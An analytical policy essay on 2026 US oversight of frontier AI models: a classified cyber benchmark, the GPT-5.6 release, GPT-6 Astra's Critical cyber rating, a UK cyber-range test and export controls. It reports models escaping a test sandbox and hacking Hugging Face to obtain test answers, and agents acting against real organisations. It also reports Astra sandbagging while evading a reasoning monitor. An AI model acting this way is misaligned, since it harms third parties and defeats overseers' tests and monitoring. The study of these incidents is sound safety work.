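Much of the order is about defending computer networks. The Treasury, for example, had until July 2 to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers the review of new models in section 3. Trump put three departments in charge of the review and gave them 60 days to set it up: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity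 agency. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role.

#### The classified benchmark

The departments must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

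The wording of Trump's order leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects to one official doing both without outside validation. The criticism is fair even if the test has to stay secret, because security-cleared experts from another agency could check the scoring without publishing the questions.

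Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, made a related complaint in an online post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He argued that a developer that declines to hand over its model still cannot refuse the label, which the NSA assigns "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the agency can hardly benchmark an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. The order also attaches no legal duty to the label, although other officials could later treat the label as evidence that a model is dangerous.

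The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order also has no compute threshold. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), small specialised models and cheap open-weight ones fall below the cyber threshold for now because they are not good enough at finding vulnerabilities on their own. They could cross it later without getting bigger.

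#### Early access

Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is a covered frontier model. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. This is much like Project Glasswing, except that the government now helps choose who takes part.

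The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though people often describe them as the time before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners then have the model to themselves, so a developer could finish the government's 30 days and still not know when it could sell the model to everyone else.

Even 30 days is a long time in this industry, where the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases in 2026 was 49 days, according to a tracker cited by R&D World. How much a review delays a launch depends on how early it starts. If the government tests a version that the developer is still improving, the review can run alongside the company's own work, but the results may not hold for the finished product. Testing the finished product gives better evidence but is more likely to delay the launch.

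#### The clause on licensing

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. A White House official later told Axios that the order bars any such requirement, which overstates the clause. The clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for such a requirement. Trump expressly preserved their powers under other laws in section 5, where he also said that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

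Lutnick's letter of June 12 relied on export control law, so it did not breach the clause. If an official did breach it, the order would not give a developer grounds to sue.

### GPT-5.6

The administration first used its new approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, before officials had written the framework. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release the model only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

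The same source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. Officials had supported Anthropic's caution over Mythos Preview in April, so it would have been odd for them to ignore a comparable model in June.

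OpenAI had reasons to think a wider launch was safe. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. It therefore stayed below "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework. The company had trained the models to refuse harmful hacking requests and added classifiers that could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed it. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. But OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

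On June 26 OpenAI opened a limited preview of Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports around 20 participating organisations, all government-approved. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which sounds more like notification than approval. The company presented its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, as Fortune (2026) noted, but it plainly disliked the arrangement. Altman announced the limited preview online as "bad news", and OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including the people who defend networks.

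CAISI, at the Commerce Department, then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company the green light for a broad launch. The White House disputed this, and an official said "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from government leadership, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman described "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent. The models went on general release on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, 13 days after the preview began.

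A 13-day delay isn't long, and the company says it used the time to make changes. But the process differed somewhat from the one Trump had described in June. Commerce played a much larger part than its consulting role suggested, and the main dispute was over the date of general release, which the order does not cover. Outsiders also had no published standard for judging whether the delay was too long or too short.

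### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was complete and that the administration had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House would not say what the final version contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump had ordered officials to classify the benchmark, and the threshold is also secret, but he had not ordered them to classify the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

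The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies present have largely had to rely on memory. The public knows about its contents only through people who described it to reporters.

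Axios reported in August that, according to those people, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but clearly defines neither term. "National-security risks" could include biology, which the benchmark in the order does not measure. A month later, one source summed up the definition for Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A large laboratory can manage with this definition because it can ask the government what it covers, but a smaller company may not know whether it is supposed to ask.

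The reported terms include sensible precautions against theft of the developers' model weights. The government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Various officials would take part in the review, with no single agency in charge. That could bring in more expertise, but it also makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a delay. Officials seem to have preferred better evidence over starting the review earlier, since they encouraged companies to submit models close to their release versions.

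The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. That seems backwards for security, since a developer can't recall open weights. However, a voluntary review was never likely to reach the strongest open models, which come from Chinese companies. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the review depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that."

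The secrecy drew criticism from both advocates of regulation and some in industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public does not work "if only tech companies know what's in" it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in industry worried that companies that were not briefed might stay out because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to.

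The final text also contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly, Axios found in September. The gap was conspicuous by then because an OpenAI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest cyber threshold. The framework was still unpublished that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is important to allies that lost access to Mythos 5 in June.

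### The accord and the task force

The administration has not named the companies taking part in the review. It did name the companies whose leaders signed a different agreement with Trump on September 29, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

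Trump posted the accord online the same day. The companies promised to adopt robust internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". None of those steps involves the government testing a model before its release, so the accord doesn't replace the August framework. The accord also says that Congress might one day turn the commitments into law.

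On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members. The task force has 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

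Section 3 names no role for Clayton's office, and Trump announced the group as a body to coordinate and report, not to review individual models. But a report on federal responsibility could easily recommend changes to the review. The group's members are also senior enough to settle disputes between agencies, which would have been useful in June.

### Is it licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the October 13 Lawfare article, made the fullest case that the review is a licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He concedes that no single step created the system, but argues that it emerged from the Anthropic controls, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and a secret framework. Together, in his view, these let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who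 gets it early and when the public can have it. He treats the June letter as an implied threat to every other developer.

Critics on the right have said much the same. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. As early as June 18, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

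The White House answers that developers alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is legally correct, because a licensing system makes it unlawful to act without permission, and no law obliged OpenAI to wait for the government's agreement. OpenAI's conduct also gives the defence some support. The company began working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the controls on Anthropic, so it can't have started cooperating out of fear of Lutnick's letter.

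There is also a security case for the review. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in weapons that no private developer can match. An official who knows that a foreign intelligence service is working on a particular kind of attack could test for it without telling the developer why. Voluntary review can begin as soon as both sides agree, while a permit system would need legislation. Developers might well prefer a fast informal process to a slow formal one. In June, OpenAI objected to restricting access but said in the same announcement that it wanted a "repeatable process".

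Whether the review is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused over Fable 5, and the export controls followed. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later, while those controls were still in force. OpenAI would have been reckless to ignore that example, whatever the order says about licensing. Conner's description is therefore basically right for GPT-5.6: OpenAI wanted a general launch, officials asked it to hold back, and it waited until it believed they had agreed.

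It is less clear that this amounts to a system. A licensing agency normally has criteria and a deadline, and it gives reasons that an applicant can challenge. OpenAI dealt with several offices, and the White House denied that any of them could approve the company's model. Thierer's word "arbitrary" is therefore easier to defend than "burdensome", given that the whole delay lasted 13 days. An unstructured review can be worse for a developer than a licensing requirement, because the developer has nothing to appeal and can't show that officials treated a competitor more leniently.

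Conner worries most about political abuse. He imagines the administration secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluding its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He offers both as hypotheticals, but an outsider would have great difficulty discovering either under the present arrangements. The order says early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which would rule out a party committee, but nobody can enforce that in court.

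Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. Disclosure may be the hardest of these safeguards to design, since a public explanation of why a model is dangerous could show attackers where to look. Publishing the framework itself carries much less of that risk, because the benchmark and the threshold could stay classified. Bills now before Congress would make parts of the federal review mandatory.

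## GPT-6 Astra, AI agents and thresholds set by developers

The federal threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, but the leading developers publish thresholds for their own models. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to do the research that produces better models. In each area, a model can reach the High level or the Critical level above it. OpenAI itself decides which level a model has reached and whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

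### The test for "Critical"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
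- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user gives it "only a high level desired goal".

A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so there is no patch. A hardened system has extra protections against attack. The first condition covers making the tools for an attack, and the second carrying out a whole attack.

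Neither condition depends on what attackers could already do without the model. In Hoefer's terms, they test capability and not uplift, so a model would stay Critical even if an equally good one were free to download. They also leave a lot to judgement, because the test doesn't specify a number for "many" and security experts can disagree about whether a system is hardened.

Other developers have approached cyber thresholds differently. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set its threshold at the point where a model gives attackers enough uplift to cause additional severe harm. This is closer to what a government cares about, but it requires estimating real-world harm, which no benchmark measures directly. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate.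 If a government adopted a developer's threshold, the models it restricted could depend on which developer it chose.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that the company could not rule out Critical capability. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different old one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training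 data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the official public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

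The security company Irregular, an outside tester, gave a more reserved assessment. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

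OpenAI evidently counts an official browser release as hardened, while Irregular applies a stricter standard. One browser and one operating system are also rather few to count as "many" systems. The evidence OpenAI published in September falls a little short of a strict reading of the first condition, though the company withheld details that could have exposed unpatched products. The rating was still sensible, because tests like these show only the minimum a model can do. Someone with better tools or more time may get more out of it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a lower rating, since this one delayed its most important product.

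Applying a capability threshold also depends on the model doing its best in the test. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. This matters little for the cyber rating, since Astra reached the top level anyway, but it matters more for self-improvement and the Critical level in biology, where Astra scored below the threshold.

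### The delay and the release

OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the company's August 7 announcement. During that time, it tightened its internal security as well as the product's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some frontier training after a security incident in July. The company held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. It also encrypted stored copies of the model and stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standards.

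Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, OpenAI offered vetted security teams GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the older model with looser limits on security work. Many defenders had complained that frontier models refused too many of their requests.

OpenAI released Astra much as Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as one underlying model with different limits for different users. The public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend these functions to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its trusted access programme.

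The public version has several layers of protection. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also check requests and answers, and accounts that look risky face stricter limits. Another monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

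In August OpenAI promised that "relevant government agencies" would test Astra. Before the release, one such agency, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested how easily Astra could evade monitoring. It found that Astra followed instructions about what to put in its written reasoning 93% of the time, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute didn't have time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

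OpenAI's leadership decided, on the advice of an internal safety group, that the safeguards were good enough. The company presented the delay of Astra as its own choice. In June, by contrast, it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, even though it rated that model only High. US law did not require OpenAI to delay Astra, and the company deserves some credit for not rewriting its own threshold, which it could have done. But it also wrote the test, ran most of the evaluations and judged the results, and it published only a summary of the safeguards report used to make the decision.

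### The UK test of December 1

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On December 1, UK AISI reported a much more demanding test of both Astra models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

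The network has separate user account systems for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. Unlike the designers of many such exercises, UK AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research systems.

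| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra has one fewer run because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026).

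The comparison between models is the most reliable part of the result, because all of them were tested on the same network. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so public models went from never solving this network to always solving it in about eight weeks. The test is also better evidence for the Critical rating than most of what OpenAI had in September. It closely matches the second condition, because the models were given only a goal and worked out new techniques and built their own tools to reach it.

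Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside. UK AISI had to switch off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with none of the cloud services that most organisations use. But UK AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could improve the models' performance.

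The testers also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results therefore do not reflect the models in public use. The results show what a thief could do with stolen weights. An official deciding whether foreigners may use Astra over the internet would need a second test with the safeguards on. A test without safeguards would be the right one for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

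Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. A security team might have noticed something in 15 hours, let alone 42. Irregular's results suggest that this omission matters. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but it succeeded in 52% of Irregular's tests of evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Zero Energy therefore measured the skills that had improved most and largely left out one that had barely improved. The small gain in evasion is some reassurance to a large bank, but less to a small company with no one monitoring its network at night.

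Both Astra models are at the top level of OpenAI's scale, so the scale can't show that the newer one did the same job for about 40% of the cost, at $168 per attack instead of $429. A spy agency can easily afford either price, but the difference would matter to a criminal attacking thousands of companies, and therefore to a government that worries about criminals as well as foreign intelligence services.

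### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the security incident that led OpenAI to pause training in July, its own models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit software. To see their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and turned off the classifiers that customers' requests pass through. The test environment gave them no direct access to the internet, but they found a way to reach it. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

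Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public. OpenAI later found that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the same incident.

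Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learned the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were fixated on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to do it.

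UK AISI had a similar accident the same month. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test in which the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. The case complicates proposals for governments to test every frontier model before release, since each extra tester is another place from which an agent can escape. The testing still seems worth doing, but testers need containment as strong as the developer's.

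### Use inside the company

Export controls had little to do with the Hugging Face intrusion. The weights stayed with OpenAI, and the harm did not depend on any foreign person receiving them. Commerce could have required a licence before OpenAI shared the prototype with foreign staff, but an American company running its own model on its own computers in the United States is not exporting it. One could argue that sending attack code to a server is an export, but only if the server was abroad.

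The voluntary federal review would not have helped much either. Its 30 days of early access come before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, and OpenAI never planned to share the prototype with anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been through weeks of government testing. Based on tests after the intrusion, OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The public version was therefore probably safer in this respect than the one OpenAI was using to test for dangerous capabilities.

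Ordinary law fits better, but still awkwardly. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access computers without permission, and no OpenAI employee chose Hugging Face as a target. A negligence claim might be stronger, but it would come only after the damage, and a court would have to decide what a careful developer should have done in a situation with almost no precedent.

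OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards on a model's use inside the company once the model is rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, and Astra was the first model it rated Critical, so neither of the two models that broke into another company's systems had that rating. The threshold for strict internal controls was too high, at least for models running with their safeguards off.

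OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards. It monitors all of Astra's internal work that involves tools, and the monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop a task. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it stays within the limits people set. In one test, based on the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible problems and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test after learning how the earlier models had failed, and a new model may misbehave in a way nobody has thought to test.

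A legal rule on internal use could require developers to contain their most capable models to a certain standard, or to tell the government when they start testing one. Both requirements would be hard to enforce because outsiders can't see the work. Heavy requirements might also discourage the tests that reveal a model's dangers. A duty to report serious incidents seems the easiest rule to start with. OpenAI and Hugging Face both disclosed this incident voluntarily, and a duty would matter most for a company less willing to do so.

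### What a threshold for agents could measure

Besides cyber capabilities, developers worry that agents that carry out AI research could speed up progress faster than anyone can prepare for it. OpenAI's 2025 framework set the High level for self-improvement at roughly the point where a model was as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's policy that year had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company.

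OpenAI put Astra below High in this area. One test used 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, above GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In other tests, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model or improve an existing one on a single chip. OpenAI notes that success at that scale doesn't show that a model could design and run the training of a frontier model.

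A government could use results like these to set a threshold by choosing a task length and a success rate. For example, the threshold might cover any model that completes at least half of all three-hour research tasks unaided. That would be easier to explain than a score on a secret benchmark, but which models it covered would depend largely on the tasks chosen. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra defeated four of the five programs that run code but only five of the fourteen that read files. A 50% threshold would cover Astra if the test used only the first kind of program, but not if it used only the second.

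Counting how often agents succeed at a developer's real work would be more realistic, but the result would depend on which tasks researchers give them. Researchers presumably choose work they expect the agents to manage, and try harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents became much more capable. Only the company can see the tasks, and it would have an incentive to count them favourably if a licence depended on the result. A government would do better to use a fixed set of tasks that it keeps private and updates often, even though these would be tidier than real research.

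Success at long tasks, such as spending two days tidying a database, isn't dangerous in itself. The Hugging Face intrusion became serious because the models were persistent and skilled at hacking, and they exceeded the limits of their task. A threshold for agents would therefore be more useful alongside a cyber threshold than in place of one, and it would need to test whether the agent stays within limits. This may depend as much on training and safeguards as on ability, so two versions of the same model could fall on different sides of the threshold.

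### Programming skill and hacking skill

Governments would find it hard to restrict a model's hacking ability without also restricting its programming ability, because a programmer looking for a bug and an attacker looking for a way in start with much the same work. Each reads the code, works out what its author assumed, and looks for an input that breaks the assumption. The programmer then fixes the flaw, while the attacker uses it to take control of the machine. Taking control is difficult, but it is mostly more programming. After Astra had broken into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI asked it to write reports and patches for the flaws it had found.

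Astra's cybersecurity and coding skills also improved together. The August evaluations that raised the alarm showed large advances in both cybersecurity and coding by agents, and at launch OpenAI called the model the best to date for software engineering. One model can't prove that the two always improve together, and Irregular's results on evasion show that some hacking skills can improve while others don't. Evading a security team has less in common with ordinary programming than finding a flaw does. A threshold based on evasion might therefore catch fewer ordinary coding models, but it would also miss a model that can't evade detection but can produce exploits for a human attacker.

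Developers can train a model to refuse to write exploits, but the ability remains and the refusals also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, its staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded events. The safety filters on commercial frontier models blocked their analysis of the attack commands because the filters could not adequately distinguish studying an attack from preparing one. The staff used an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

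Trusted access deals with this better than refusals alone because it depends on who is asking. But it requires the developer to check users' identities, and it works only while the weights stay on the developer's computers. A threshold based on skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is much less selective. As coding models improve, it will probably cover most of the best ones, including those American companies most want to sell abroad.

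## Controls on hacking software and whether a model falls under them

The United States already controls exports of hacking tools. Whether a product is covered depends mainly on what its makers designed it to do, not on how well it performs, so the control doesn't cover most ordinary programming tools and probably doesn't cover most frontier models.

### How the control came about

The control began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on common export lists for conventional arms and for items with both civilian and military uses. The members change the lists by consensus each December, and each government then writes the changes into its own law. In 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software", meaning code that gets past a device's defences.

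The definition, which BIS later put into the EAR, has two parts. First, it covers only software designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Second, the software must extract or alter data, or make a program run instructions from outside. An exploit that escapes a browser's sandbox and takes over the computer meets both parts, but code that only crashes the browser does not.

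In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), BIS proposed requiring a licence to send these tools to any country except Canada. The rule would have covered penetration-testing products, which security teams use to find weak points by attacking their own or their clients' networks. It would also have treated proprietary vulnerability research as controlled technology, and BIS would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day capability. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to explain to a German company how an attacker could exploit the company's own product.

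BIS received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters objected that the entries covered more than intended and that licensing would burden legitimate work. Many also thought that the control on technology could cripple security research.

The US government went back to Wassenaar and renegotiated the entries instead of amending its draft. The members published the result in December 2017, and it met the researchers' main objections. They replaced "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it with the narrower "command and control", which means directing the software once it is on a victim's machine. They also exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack, as well as software that only provides basic updates.

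BIS adopted the revised text in October 2021, and the rule took effect in March 2022 (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022, *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*). That was more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision.

### What the entries cover

BIS's rule has three main entries for intrusion software:

- 4D004 covers software that someone has "specially designed" or modified for one of three purposes: the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software.
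- 4A005 covers systems, equipment and components for the same three purposes.
- 4E001.c covers "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software.

Intrusion software itself is not on the list. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that even an unpublished exploit is not controlled under these entries. A company can send the exploit abroad, but it may need a licence for a platform that builds exploits, delivers them or controls them afterwards. The distinction makes sense because defenders constantly send each other malicious code. If exploits were on the list, an antivirus company might need a licence to send a sample to its own laboratory in Prague. Vendors, by contrast, sell platforms to one government after another. Oddly, 4E001.c still covers the know-how for writing an exploit, though not the finished exploit.

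4E001.c doesn't apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response." Vulnerability disclosure means working on a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, and cyber incident response means giving necessary information about an attack to the people responsible for dealing with it. BIS reads both terms fairly strictly, so sharing exploit know-how for general research doesn't qualify if the recipient has nothing to fix.

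For everything else, BIS created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows exports to most of the world without a licence. According to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the exception does not cover countries under the tightest US sanctions, such as Cuba and Iran. It also generally excludes government users in a longer list of countries, including China, Israel and Taiwan. It excludes private users in China and some other countries too, unless they are banks, insurers or hospitals, or the export is for disclosure or incident response. Nobody may use ACE if they have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

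Surprisingly, ACE would let an American company sell an attack platform to a Chinese bank but not, for general use, to a Chinese software company. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) criticised the exception as so dependent on the facts of each sale that it would help only a narrow group of exporters. BIS, however, estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for ACE and only 50 would need a licence application. These figures are rough because BIS extrapolated them from data on other exports, but the exception is clearly generous to companies that can afford legal advice on it.

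### Three products

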